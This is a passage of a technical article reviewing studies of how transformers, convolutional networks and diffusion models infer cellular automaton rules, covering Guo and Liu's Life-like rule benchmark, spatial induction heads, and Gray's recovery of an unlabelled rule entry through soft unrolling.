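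In the construction with a shared head, attention delivers a mixture, so the pattern should become readable only after the MLP has separated it. With dedicated heads, it should be readable straight after attention. In both constructions, the probabilities should be readable after layer 2's attention. The probe results matched these predictions in all three settings.

As with the neighbour counts in the Hacker News transformer, the pattern can only have reached a single token through attention. None of the probes tested for the complete rule, and a spatial induction head doesn't have to assemble one, because it retrieves one entry of the rule table at a time, using the history as the table. Burtsev had thought it helpful for networks to output the rule, but these networks predicted almost perfectly without having to do so.

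### What the design settled in advance

Some of this agreement follows from how Kazemian and colleagues built the networks. In layer 1, one kind has exactly as many heads as there are cells to gather and no MLP, while the other has one head and an MLP. Both have a single head in layer 2. A network without an MLP in layer 1 cannot use one there to make the pattern readable. And if layer 2 matches patterns, layer 1 has to gather them. An ordinary transformer has several heads and an MLP in every layer, and usually many layers, so it could divide the work in other ways.

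The design did not specify which cells the heads should attend to, or that the token 7 places back is sometimes the cell "above". The networks also had far more capacity than the constructions need. For the deterministic grid rules, they represented each token with 1,024 numbers, while the dedicated-heads construction uses 30. They still gathered and matched, which is evidence that training favours this solution, at least within these two layouts.

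### From five cells to nine

Kazemian and colleagues ran experiments on neighbourhoods of up to five cells and treated Life's nine-cell neighbourhood only in theory. By their formulas, a dedicated-heads network for two-state rules on the 3 by 3 block needs twelve heads and 38 numbers per token, hardly more than the grid they trained on.

The length of the history is a bigger obstacle. Elser estimates that it takes about 4,600 random cells to show all 512 patterns of the 3 by 3 block. On an 8 by 8 board, that is about 72 steps, or more than 5,000 tokens, compared with 504 in the deterministic grid experiments. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If that applied here, a history ten times as long would make the induction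 head take a hundred times as long to emerge. However, they studied a minimal task and a modified transformer. Kazemian and colleagues also trained networks on elementary-type rules with sequences of 4,160 tokens, for an illustration.

For a Life-like rule, matching exact patterns also wastes evidence. The outcome depends only on a cell's situation (its state and its number of live neighbours), so a precedent with the same situation is just as good if its neighbours are arranged differently. One step of a half-full random 8 by 8 board shows about 60 of the 512 patterns but about 13 of the 18 situations. A cell on another such board would have a pattern already seen 12 per cent of the time and a situation already seen 96 per cent of the time. To use this, layer 1 would have to supply a neighbour count, as the averaging attention of the Hacker News transformer did, and layer 2 would have to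 match on it. The experiments don't show whether training would find that version, and Guo and Liu report that standard transformers fail on held-out Life-like rules.

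## Why standard models fail on unseen Life-like rules

Spatial induction heads worked almost perfectly in two-layer transformers. When Guo and Liu tested a two-layer transformer on Life-like rules it had not seen, it completed only about a quarter of its rollouts correctly. In their experiments, published in September 2026, they also tested convolutional networks, larger transformers and diffusion models, and looked for a small change that would fix each failure.

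### Eight frames to read, eight to predict

The model receives eight successive frames of an 8 by 8 grid with joined edges and has to produce the next eight, 512 cells in all. Guo and Liu divided the Life-like rules at random into a training half and a test half. They avoided simpler splits, such as odd and even rule numbers, because the binary digits of a rule's number are the entries of its table, so all odd-numbered rules, for instance, turn a dead cell with no live neighbours into a live one.

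The test has four levels:

| Level | Rules in the test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life only | apply one known rule |
| 2 | rules from the training half, on new boards | work out which rule applies |
| 3 | held-out rules | infer the rule from the frames |
| 4 | held-out rules, with a needed outcome missing from the frames | use a regularity shared by a family of rules |

Levels 2 and 3 include only sequences whose frames cover every situation the model needs. Without this filter, a third of the sequences would require an outcome that the frames never showed, and any model would have to guess. Guo and Liu set a network by hand to infer the rule, and it completed 80 per cent of unfiltered rollouts and every rollout that passed the filter.

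The standard convolutional network takes the eight frames stacked on top of each other as input. The standard transformer reads the frames cell by cell and has a learned code for each position in the sequence. The standard *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until eight predicted frames remain. The table gives the percentage of rollouts without a single wrong cell, averaged over three training runs and cut to one decimal:

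| | Parameters | Life | Training rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional network | 116,000 | 100 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 |
| transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| transformer, 6 layers | 2.9 million | 100 | 39.5 | 37.3 |
| transformer, 8 layers | 6.6 million | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| diffusion model | 86,000 | 24.9 | 0 | 0 |

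The networks find held-out rules hardly more difficult than training rules. This suggests that they are bad at inferring any rule from eight frames, rather than that they memorised the training rules and failed to generalise. The diffusion model is further limited because its four layers can use only the last four of the eight frames.

### Nearly every cell right, few rollouts right

Earlier studies mostly scored such models by cell accuracy. If errors are independent, a model with a cell accuracy of 0.999 gets only about 60 per cent of rollouts entirely right. To get 99 per cent right, it could predict only about one cell in 51,000 wrongly.

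Guo and Liu measured both quantities on held-out rules. They retrained five designs from earlier work on their own data, in versions with 0.5 to 1.5 million parameters, so their figures do not describe the original models. The table shows three of these designs and the standard convolutional network:

| | Cells right, one step ahead | Rollouts right |
|---|---|---|
| LifeGPT | 99.8% | 64.2% |
| convolutional network | 96.3% | 18.9% |
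| AutomataGPT | 93.5% | 16.2% |
| Burtsev's transformer | 92.7% | 3.9% |

LifeGPT's average comes from three runs that varied widely, at 94.9, 50.9 and 46.8 per cent of rollouts. It is the best model in this comparison, but the comparison leaves out the four-layer transformer, which did better.

Assuming that errors are independent gives only a rough estimate of how many rollouts a network will complete. Under that assumption, the convolutional network's cell accuracy would let it complete fewer than one rollout in a hundred million, but it completed almost one in five. Its errors must be concentrated in some rollouts, while others are easy.

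A model can get more cells right than another and still complete fewer rollouts. Two of the three runs of Burtsev's transformer got about 98 per cent of cells right, more than the convolutional network, but completed only 4 per cent of rollouts. A transformer that ignores the frames got about two thirds of cells right and also completed 4 per cent, presumably on boards that had become uniform.

A single wrong entry in the rule table can make a network fail most rollouts while its cell accuracy stays high. On random boards with half the cells live, one cell in 512 is a dead cell with eight live neighbours. A network that is wrong only about this case has a cell accuracy of 99.8 per cent. But the case comes up at least once among 512 cells from these boards about 63 per cent of the time, so the network would complete only about 37 per cent of rollouts of that size.

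### Neighbours on a flattened grid

To predict a cell, a transformer has to find the nine cells of its 3 by 3 block among the tokens of the previous frame. The standard transformer did this perfectly for Life when it used learned position codes. Guo and Liu then replaced these codes with *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which most language models use. RoPE rotates each token's query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The two-layer transformer completed only 39.1 per cent of Life rollouts with RoPE.

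The joined edges probably caused the errors, as they do for the fixed distance scores that Kazemian and colleagues analysed. A cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but it is only 57 tokens back for a cell in the first column. This would explain why 95 per cent of the errors fell on the 28 border cells, which make up 44 per cent of the board.

When Guo and Liu encoded row and column separately, keeping the number of parameters and the starting weights the same, the transformer completed every Life rollout in all three runs. Encodings with deliberately wrong periods worked about as well as one with the board's own period of eight cells, although Guo and Liu had predicted that the board's period would work best.

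On held-out rules, the benefit of the two-dimensional encoding depended on the size of the network. The two-layer transformer completed 17.2 per cent of rollouts with the one-dimensional encoding and 15.8 per cent with the two-dimensional one, while the four-layer transformer improved from 82.6 to 99.3 per cent. The four-layer result weakens the general claim that standard models fail, because two-dimensional RoPE is an established method for images and the rest of the network is standard. Guo and Liu treat the comparison as descriptive only. They had also predicted that two-dimensional positions would improve networks with an additional repair, described next, but the gains did not reach the thresholds they had set.

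### Joining a situation to its outcome

A convolutional network has direct access to each cell's neighbours and predicts Life perfectly, but it completed only 18.9 per cent of rollouts on held-out rules. Five times as much training raised this to about 21 per cent. Guo and Liu attribute the failure to the outcome of each situation appearing one frame later, so the network has to connect the two before it can use them as an example of the rule.

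They call this requirement temporal locality. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, to mean limiting a transformer to a planet's most recent positions. This limit led the transformer to represent forces instead of fitting an ellipse to the whole orbit.

The fix for the transformer adds to each token the states of the 3 by 3 block around its cell in the previous frame. Each token then contains a complete example of the rule, with the block as input and the cell's own state as output. This change added 704 parameters to the two-layer transformer and raised its held-out score from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent. The four-layer transformer's score rose from 85.6 to 99.9 per cent.

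The attached block also supplies spatial information, so this comparison does not show that timing was the problem. Even with the block attached, the transformer needs its position codes and completes only 8 per cent of rollouts without them. One likely reason is that each token predicts the next cell in reading order, and the attached block lacks three of the cells in that next cell's block.

To isolate the effect of timing, Guo and Liu built another small attention model whose memory of past cells comes from a convolution over either one frame or several adjacent frames. With single frames, the model completed 87.9 per cent of held-out rollouts with learned positions and 15.6 per cent with none. With any window that spans a situation and its outcome, it completed at least 99.8 per cent, with or without positions. All versions had 144,050 parameters, though those with shorter windows left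 some unused. The 87.9 per cent result shows that a network can learn to pair situations with outcomes by itself, but building in the pairing makes the network far more reliable.

A very small network is enough once each cell's situation is paired with its outcome. In ordinary attention, a key and its value come from the same token. A *KV shift* takes the key from a cell in one frame and the value from the same cell in the next, so a query that matches the situation retrieves its outcome. Guo and Liu combined this with a small convolution that encodes each cell's situation. The network has 2,625 parameters and completed all 2,048 held-out test rollouts in each of three runs. The eight-layer transformer has about 2,500 times as many parameters, but the comparison is uneven because the designers built most of the algorithm into the small network.

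A convolutional version counts transitions instead of searching. It assigns each transition observed in the frames to one of 36 categories (18 situations with two possible outcomes each) and adds up the transitions in each category. These counts give it the rule table, in which it looks up the current situation. With learned filters, the network completed 99.7 per cent of held-out rollouts. In its imperfect runs, the network lacked a working detector for one of the two rarest situations.

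Guo and Liu also examined a transformer that had to learn the pairing from separately encoded frames. Much like an induction head, it learned to attend to the same cell one frame earlier, and it completed 88.8 per cent of held-out rollouts. Most of its errors involved situations that had occurred only once or twice. At the first predicted step, it mispredicted 7 to 23 per cent of cells whose situation had occurred once, depending on the run, and none of the 119,722 cells whose situation had occurred at least 17 times. Its attention was so spread out that many near matches could outweigh a single exact one.

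Whether a standard transformer learned to use the evidence in the frames also depended heavily on chance. A run either began to do so within 18,000 steps or never did, even when training continued to 200,000 steps. At each of the two largest sizes, one run in three never learned to, which lowers the averages for those sizes in the first table of results. The starting seed did not determine the outcome, because one eight-layer run reached 84.7 per cent while a longer run with the same seed failed to learn.

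Guo and Liu predicted that the standard transformer's accuracy on held-out rules would stay between about 0 and 5 per cent and would rise steadily with width. Both predictions were wrong, but Guo and Liu were right that no model size would reach perfect accuracy.

### Settling each frame before the next

The diffusion model has another problem, even on Life. It removes noise from all eight predicted frames at once, so it works on each frame while the previous one is still uncertain. In an eight-layer version trained on Life, 98.7 per cent of boards were correct at the fourth predicted frame, but only 54 per cent at the fifth. The share then levelled off at about 44 per cent, presumably because many of the remaining boards had stopped changing.

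Guo and Liu kept the trained weights and changed only the order of generation. They used *causal freezing*, a technique from video generation in which the model finishes the first frame and holds it fixed while generating the second. With eight network calls per rollout, 42.2 per cent of Life rollouts were correct under joint generation and 99.9 per cent under causal freezing. The network could evidently compute Life's update, but not reliably when it generated the frames together.

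Joint generation could work in principle. If each call to the network applied the rule to the current version of every frame, the first predicted frame would be correct after one call, the second after two and all eight after eight. The network did not learn this procedure in training. Using 49 calls instead of eight hardly helped, and doubling the depth from four to eight layers delayed the collapse by only one frame.

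Freezing does not help a network infer a rule. On held-out rules, the eight-layer network averaged about 16 per cent with joint generation and 11 per cent with freezing. Freezing did raise the scores of denoising networks with the pairing of situations and outcomes built in, but by very different amounts. Two rose from an average of 4.7 to 76.3 per cent, while others trained with different settings rose from 4.5 to 27.9 per cent. The same design reached 99.4 per cent when trained for frame-by-frame generation from the start.

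The choice of pairing also mattered in this design. The KV shift completed 49.0 per cent of held-out rollouts, while a convolution over two frames completed 97.7 per cent. Guo and Liu had expected the KV shift to work as well as the convolution.

### Billiards, colliding balls and waves

Freezing made almost no difference when the future was easier to calculate. Guo and Liu trained the eight-layer network on three balls moving at constant velocity across a 16 by 16 grid. Joint generation completed 99.2 per cent of rollouts, and freezing completed 100 per cent.

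One explanation is that a ball's position several frames ahead follows directly from its current position and velocity. The network can predict that later frame without calculating the ones in between, whereas for Life it has to apply the rule repeatedly. Several Life boards can also lead to the same next board, so a later frame cannot confirm a guess about an earlier one.

Results with collisions give some support to this account. In a second version, balls that land on the same cell destroy each other, so a ball's path no longer depends only on its own position and velocity. On the 26 test boards where the first collision happened in the predicted frames, joint generation completed about 82 per cent of rollouts, and freezing completed all of them. But the failures occurred in the last one or two frames, where a single pass through the network reaches back to only one observed frame. One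 frame does not show velocity, so the network's limited reach may be part of the cause.

Another result suggests that Life may not have to be generated one frame at a time. When Guo and Liu let the network finalize every frame with a confidence score of at least 0.99, it needed an average of only 1.60 calls to produce eight Life frames and still completed 99.8 per cent of rollouts. For billiards, it needed 1.97 calls and completed 95.2 per cent. Guo and Liu had predicted that Life would need more calls than billiards.

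They also ran three small experiments with continuous quantities:

- **Waves on a ring.** When a wave only drifted and spread, joint generation had the lower error in all three runs. Freezing had the lower error in all three when the wave followed Burgers' equation, under which it also steepens into a front. The differences were only about 6 per cent of the error.
- **Beads joined by springs.** A network that passed messages between the wrong beads had a clearly higher error than one that used the true neighbours. Allowing messages between all pairs of beads was about as good as using only the true neighbours.
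- **Particles that repel each other.** Limiting messages to particles close enough to interact reduced the error by about 4 per cent.

The wave results fit the contrast between billiards and Life, but the effect is far smaller and its cause is unknown. The results on beads and particles do not show that a network learned the physical law, because a simulator using the average coefficients from training was about as accurate as the networks on linear springs and more accurate on the other springs and on the particles.

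### When the frames do not contain the answer

At the fourth level, the model must infer an outcome that the frames never show. Guo and Liu used only rules in which a dead cell and a live cell have opposite outcomes when both have three live neighbours, and also when both have four. There are 2^16 = 65,536 such rules. Life is not one of them, because in Life any cell with three live neighbours is live at the next step.

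Suppose that, in a family of rules, live and dead cells with the same number of live neighbours always have opposite outcomes. If the frames do not show what happens to a live cell with three live neighbours, a model that knows this regularity can reverse the outcome they show for a dead cell with three. No single history reveals the regularity, so the model has to learn it from many rules during training.

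Such cases are rare. Guo and Liu generated 3.86 million sequences to find 768 for the test, so they made one in ten training sequences a case of this kind. A network trained three times as long on the natural mixture did worse in every run than one trained with the extra cases.

Two attention networks that had been perfect at level 3 lost much of their accuracy. The network with the KV shift completed 42.2 per cent of rollouts, and a similar one that encodes pairs of frames with a convolution completed 71.5 per cent. Both search the history only once. The outcome they retrieve may belong to the situation searched for or to the opposite one, and it has to be reversed only if it belongs to the opposite one, so the network must also identify which situation it came from. One run of the second network reached 99.8 per cent, so a single search can be enough, but training does not reliably produce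 this solution.

The second network averaged 99.5 per cent with four searches in succession. The network with the KV shift reached 94.1 per cent. It reached 99.5 per cent when Guo and Liu also gave more weight in training to the cells that depend on the opposite situation, but this weighting gave the network extra help because it used a label marking those cells.

The standard four-layer transformer completed 78.6 per cent, or 97.2 per cent with the previous frame's 3 by 3 block attached to each token. The convolutional network with a tally completed 98.8 per cent without such help. An empty entry in its tally shows directly that an outcome is missing. A network must be able to apply the regularity as well as learn it, and its design affects how well it can apply it, even when all the networks train on the same examples.

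### Why other two-layer transformers succeeded

The transformers in *Spatial Induction Heads* also had two layers, and they got every cell right in at least 99.89 per cent of sequences with unfamiliar rules. The two studies used different tasks and training methods. The table compares the experiment on two-dimensional grids with Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer:

| | *Spatial Induction Heads* | Guo and Liu |
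|---|---|---|
| neighbourhood patterns | 32 | 512 |
| patterns shown before the prediction | all 32 | at most 448 |
| length of sequence | 504 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| separator tokens between rows | yes | no |
| numbers that represent each token | 1,024 | 64 |
| attention heads in the first layer | 1 or 8 | 4 |
| sequences processed in training | up to 250 million | about 20 million |
| network reported | best checkpoint | final state, average of three runs |

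The number of patterns is probably the most important difference. When the history contains all 32 patterns, a transformer can always find an identical neighbourhood and copy what followed. Eight frames of an 8 by 8 board contain 7 × 64 = 448 transitions, too few to include all 512 patterns of the 3 by 3 block. If the boards were random and half full, about 42 per cent of the patterns would be missing. The transformer therefore has to pool patterns that belong to the same situation, and learn in training which ones do.

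Differences in scoring explain little of the gap between the two studies' results. Kazemian and colleagues emphasise cell accuracy, but the 99.89 per cent is the share of sequences predicted without any error. Their sequences have 96 to 144 predicted cells, compared with Guo and Liu's 512. At the same error rate per cell, their weakest network would still get about 99.5 per cent of 512-cell sequences entirely right.

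The number of heads is also unlikely to matter much by itself, because Kazemian and colleagues had almost equal success with one head and with several. Network size may matter more. In single runs on training rules, Guo and Liu raised their two-layer transformer's score from 21.0 to 46.1 per cent by tripling its width, and to 66.2 per cent by using six layers at the original width.

Differences in training and in how each team selected its results could account for some of the rest. Kazemian and colleagues' networks processed up to about twelve times as many sequences as Guo and Liu's, with settings chosen for each task. Kazemian and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that did best on separate validation rules, while Guo and Liu averaged the final state of three runs, including any that had got stuck. Guo and Liu's main results come from one small grid, one family of rules and networks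 with at most 6.6 million parameters, so they do not show that larger or longer-trained standard models would fail too.

No experiment has separated these explanations. One could test whether pooling is the obstacle by keeping Kazemian and colleagues' grid, network and training, but using only rules that depend on a cell's state and the number of live cells among its four neighbours. These two values have ten combinations, which gives 1,024 possible rules. The histories would include all ten combinations but omit some of the 32 patterns that a cell and its neighbours can form. If the network failed mainly on the omitted patterns, pooling would be the obstacle. If its accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent, the cause would more likely be the size of the neighbourhood, the size of the network or the training.

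## Recovering a rule entry that was never directly supervised

At Guo and Liu's fourth level, the frames lack an outcome that the network needs, but the network has learned how to fill the gap by training on many other rules. Gray's March 2026 preprint describes a two-layer transformer without that help. It trains on only one rule, and the training error omits the outcome of one entry in that rule's table. The automata are one-dimensional, and most are elementary rules, whose tables have only eight entries.

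### Why similarity gives the wrong answer

The main test uses Rule 150, under which a cell is live at the next step exactly when an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are live. In other words, the next state is the *parity* of the three cells, also called their XOR:

| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

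Suppose the hidden entry is 111. The most similar patterns, 011, 101 and 110, each differ from it in one cell, and all three lead to a dead cell. A program that predicts by similarity would therefore output "dead", but the right answer is "live". Using all seven visible entries doesn't help, because four lead to a dead cell and three to a live one.

Gray proves this for a broad class of methods. Let w(1), w(2) and w(3) be the weights given to patterns that differ from 111 in one, two and three cells, with closer patterns never counting for less. The vote for "live" minus the vote for "dead" is

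−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3),

which can never be positive. The same holds for every other entry of Rule 150, since changing one cell always changes the parity. Further proofs cover common kernel methods, decision trees and random forests.

A preference for simple formulas also fails. *Generalization on the unseen* is the name for a test in which training covers one part of the possible inputs completely and testing uses the rest. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed that certain networks fill such gaps with a polynomial of low degree, meaning one that multiplies few inputs together. Write L, C and R for the left, centre and right cells, with 1 for live and 0 for dead. Parity is then

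L + C + R − 2(LC + LR + CR) + 4LCR.

The last term is 0 for every pattern except 111, so the formula fits the visible entries just as well without it. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) gives this kind of replacement in general form. For 111, the shortened formula gives −3 instead of the correct 1, so a network that prefers it would also be wrong. Not every network has this preference. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found that transformers may not learn the lowest-degree solution when inputs can take more than two values.

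The seven visible entries fit Rule 150 and Rule 22 equally well. Under Rule 22, a cell is live only when exactly one of the three cells is live. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* states that the error on a single missing entry, averaged over all possible tables, is one half for any learning method. Doing better on Rule 150 requires either a bias that happens to favor the correct entry or more information.

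### The trace in the second step

The additional information comes from predicting several steps. Here are three live cells on an otherwise empty row:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| step 1, Rule 150 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| step 2, Rule 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| step 1, Rule 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
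| step 2, Rule 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 1, the rules disagree only about cell d, whose neighbourhood was 111, and the training error leaves this cell out. But if the network predicts step 2 from its own prediction of step 1, a wrong value at d also makes c, d and e wrong at step 2. The true neighbourhoods of those cells at step 1 are 101, 010 and 101. None of these is the hidden pattern, 111, so the training error includes all three cells.

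Gray checked how much information this leaves by treating the problem as a set of equations. The hidden pattern appears about 12.5 times on average in a row of 101 cells, and the solver treats the outcome each time as a separate unknown. Every later cell that depends on an unknown and still counts in training gives an equation. With one step there are no equations, and the solver could identify the missing values in 0 per cent of samples. With two steps there are about 31 equations per sample, and it could identify them in 100 per cent.

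The solver has the parity rule built in, whereas the network has to learn it. However, the solver does not use the fact that all the unknowns have the same value. A network that has already learned the seven visible entries has only one bit left to determine, and a single isolated 111, as in the example, is enough to determine it.

Elser's constraint search already relied on evidence of this kind. The search needs a starting row large enough that it and the unseen rows after it together contain every input pattern. Elser warned that the answer may not be unique if the final row is nearly uniform. Gray asks whether a transformer can use the same evidence through ordinary training.

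### Passing the error back

Gray compared three training regimes:

| Regime | What the network receives for the next step | Accuracy on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| no unrolling | nothing, as it predicts one step only | 63.1% |
| hard unrolling | its own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% |
| soft unrolling | its own predictions as unrounded probabilities | 96.7% |

Rounding blocks gradient descent, just as exact logic gates would. If the network raises the probability that cell d is live from 0.2 to 0.21, both values round to 0, so nothing changes at step 2 and the gradient to the weights is zero.

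With soft unrolling, the error at step 2 can train the prediction at step 1. Let p be the network's probability that d is live at step 1, and suppose the network handles probabilities as the parity formula does. At step 2, it gives d a probability p of being live, and c and e a probability of 1 − p each. Since d should be live and the other two dead, each correct answer has probability p. With the usual logarithmic error, these three cells contribute −3 ln p, which is 4.8 at p = 0.2 and 0.3 at p = 0.9. Training can reduce this error by raising p, even though p has no target of its own.

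The figures in the table apparently come from a different rule, because 96.7 per cent is also the average Gray gives for Rule D. Under Rule D, the next state depends on five cells, two on either side of the centre. If L₂ and L₁ are the cells to the left, R₁ and R₂ those to the right, and C the centre, the rule is

L₁ XOR ((C or R₁) and (L₂ or R₂)).

Rule D's table has 32 entries, of which Gray hid eight. Similarity is a poor guide here too, although a majority vote of the five closest patterns would correctly predict 12 of the 32 entries if each were predicted with all the others visible. The comparison is good evidence that soft unrolling helps, but the proof about similarity does not apply to Rule D.

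### How often training succeeded

For the elementary rules, Gray hid each of the eight entries in turn and trained ten networks per hidden entry. A run counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of predictions for the hidden pattern were correct.

| Rule | Entries hidden | Epochs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | 50 | 41 of 80 |
| Rule 106 | 1 of 8 | 50 | 55 of 80 |
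| Rule 150, six of the patterns | 1 of 8 | 220 | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | 50 | 10 of 10 |
| Rule G (also five cells) | 8 of 32 | 50 | 10 of 10 |

All eight early successes on Rule 150 came from two patterns, 010 and 101, with four each. Gray trained for longer only on the other six patterns, which had failed every time. Of these 60 longer runs, 47 succeeded, which shows that longer training helps, but this fraction is not a success rate for the whole rule.

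The 70 per cent threshold is also lenient. A network that applied one fixed table would score either 0 or 100 per cent on the hidden pattern. A score in between means that the network's output also depends on something else, such as the cell's position or more distant cells. The best networks reached 100 per cent.

In the longer runs, the network recovered the entry for four of the patterns in all ten runs, but recovered 111 in only four and 000 in three. One possible reason is that these are the only two patterns that two adjacent cells can share. In a row of four live cells, for example, both middle cells have the neighbourhood 111. If the network gets both wrong, the two errors cancel wherever they enter the same parity calculation, which leaves two wrong cells at step 2 instead of the six that two isolated errors would cause. This does not explain why 010 and 101 were the quickest to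 learn.

Gray attributes the failures on two of the patterns to networks that found a consistent alternative rule. With exact 0s and 1s, no such rule exists for 111, because Rule 22 contradicts the second step. But a network that uses values between 0 and 1 could still get every supervised prediction right. It could output 0.3 for the hidden pattern, which counts as "dead" when scored, and then treat an input of 0.3 as live at the next step. The raw outputs of the failed runs would show whether this happened.

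Gray attributes the quick success on Rule D to its 24 visible entries, which provide more indirect evidence than Rule 150's seven. But Rules 30 and 106 also have seven visible entries, and their runs succeeded five to seven times as often as Rule 150's in the same number of epochs, so the kind of rule clearly matters too. Success on Rule D dropped abruptly as more entries were hidden. All ten runs succeeded with up to 14 of the 32 entries hidden, and none did with 16 or more. On Rule G, eight of ten runs still succeeded with 28 entries hidden. However, about 62 per cent of Rule G's entries lead to a live cell, so always guessing "live" would already come fairly close to 70 per cent accuracy.

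Accuracy on the hidden entry stayed low until accuracy on the supervised cells reached about 85 per cent, then rose sharply. Gray attributes this to the indirect signal becoming detectable only once the network makes few other mistakes. The 85 per cent mark may instead be partly a result of learning the entry. On random rows, a network that has learned everything about Rule 150 except 111 gets every supervised cell right at step 1 but only about 82 per cent at step 2, an average of 91 per cent, and errors will usually accumulate at later steps. If the supervised score includes those later steps, it cannot get much higher until the network gets the hidden entry right.

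### A polynomial that fits every rule

Gray claims that analysis of the trained networks confirms they compute XOR exactly. Part of the evidence is a polynomial fitted to the networks' outputs, with eight terms: a constant, L, C, R, LC, LR, CR and LCR. A rule on three cells has eight entries, so a polynomial with these terms can reproduce any of the 256 elementary rules without error.

The coefficients follow from the table. The constant is the output for 000. The coefficient of L is the output for 100 minus that constant, and so on up to the coefficient of LCR, which is the output for 111 minus all the other coefficients. Rule 110, for instance, becomes C + R − CR − LCR. *Boolean functions on high-dimensional expanders* (2018) recalls that every function of 0/1 inputs has exactly one such form. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives the equivalent result for inputs of −1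 and 1 by counting, since n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations and there are 2ⁿ independent products to match them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the expansion as rewriting the truth table in a different coordinate system.

If 111 is the hidden entry, it affects only the coefficient of LCR, which is 4 for Rule 150 and 3 for Rule 22. A coefficient of 4 therefore means the network got the hidden entry right, which its accuracy had already shown.

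Gray's Appendix B lists coefficients for two networks with perfect accuracy on the hidden entry. In one, the constant is −5.89, the three pairs have coefficients between −18.91 and −23.60, and LCR has 42.88. These numbers are too large to be probabilities and look like the raw scores from which the network computes probabilities. If a network gave every live cell a score of a and every dead cell −a, parity would produce a constant of −a, a coefficient of −4a for each pair and 8a for LCR. With a = 5.89, the pair and LCR coefficients would be −23.6 and 47.1, not far from the fitted values. The fit therefore adds to the rule table only that the network is about equally confident in all eight answers.

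The polynomial doesn't show how the network computes its outputs, since different circuits can compute the same function. Its coefficients also depend on the numbers chosen for live and dead cells. If live is −1 and dead is 1, the parity of the three cells is a single term, their product.

A fit of this kind could be more informative if it used scores from many different rows and included a measure of how much individual scores differ from the polynomial. A large spread would mean that cells outside the neighbourhood affect the prediction. Appendix B gives the coefficients but not the spread.

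### What the layers contain

The evidence from inside the networks is more informative, though uneven. Gray removed one layer at a time from the same two networks. Without the first layer, accuracy on the hidden pattern fell to 20.5 per cent in one network and 13.1 per cent in the other. Without the second, it fell to 0 in both. The transformer has only two layers, so removing either would damage almost any computation, and the appendix does not list the accuracy on visible patterns. A score of 0 is also easy to misread, because a damaged network that always answers "dead" gets exactly 0 if the correct outcome is "live".

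Linear probes on the activations of each cell's token gave the following accuracies:

| | Left cell | Centre cell | Right cell | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before attention | 51.6% | 100% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| after the first layer | 75.4% | 100% | 75.3% | 56.8% |
| after the second layer | 76.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Before attention, the probes for the neighbours perform at chance, as expected. The first layer may pass on only the number of live neighbours, rather than their two separate states, which would explain the 75 per cent accuracy after it. A count of 0 or 2 determines both states, while a count of 1 leaves a probe at chance, so its accuracy on random rows would be exactly 75 per cent. The count would be enough to compute parity, which depends only on how many cells are live.

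The parity itself can be read only in the second layer, so the last part of the calculation happens there. Applying the output layer to the intermediate activations gives the same result: accuracy on the hidden pattern rises from 0 per cent after the first layer to 100 per cent after the second.

Gray also flipped the states of neighbouring cells, which reduced accuracy to about 6 per cent, and then restored activations from the unaltered row. Accuracy recovered to at least 98.6 per cent at every stage, including the embedding, before any layer had acted. Recovery at the embedding must mean that the neighbours' original states were back in place and the network was processing the original row again, so the test does not show which part of the network computes parity.

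One unit in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the parity was odd and 0.00 when it was even. It is a good candidate for part of the circuit, but only an intervention on the unit would show whether the output depends on it.

These measurements do not show that the network discovered parity as a principle and used it to infer the hidden entry. Gray proves that a single transformer layer can compute any elementary rule. In the construction, two attention heads fetch the left and right cells, and each of eight ReLU units responds to one of the eight patterns. A network built this way could store the hidden outcome in the weight of a single unit, and the errors at step 2 would be enough to set that weight. The successes on Rules 30 and 106, which are not pure parity rules, also suggest that recovery does not require a simple formula for the whole table.

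### What "never seen" means here

The hidden pattern, 111, occurs throughout the training rows, and the network also sees the consequences of the correct outcome one step later. But training never directly compares the network's prediction for 111 with the right answer, so the pattern is more accurately called "never labelled" than "never seen".

Other experiments withhold different things:

| | What the researchers withhold | Where the answer comes from |
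|---|---|---|
| *Spatial Induction Heads* | the rule | earlier frames, which show the outcome of every pattern |
| Guo and Liu, fourth level | the rule and an outcome needed for the prediction | a regularity learned from other rules |
| Gray | one or more entries of a single rule | errors at later steps during training |

The networks in *Spatial Induction Heads* can look up the answer in the frames, but Gray's network cannot, so it must learn the entry in its weights.

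The distinction affects what the result proves about interpolation. Gray's proof concerns methods that receive only the seven labelled entries, whereas the transformer also receives the errors from later steps. A plain table of eight adjustable numbers, one per pattern, cannot generalise because no entry affects another, yet it would recover the hidden entry if trained with soft unrolling. Once the seven visible numbers were right, the error −3 ln p from the worked example would push the eighth towards 1. Gray did give random forests and nearest-neighbour methods the visible cells from later steps, but they predict each cell directly from the first row, so they have no intermediate prediction for a later error to correct.

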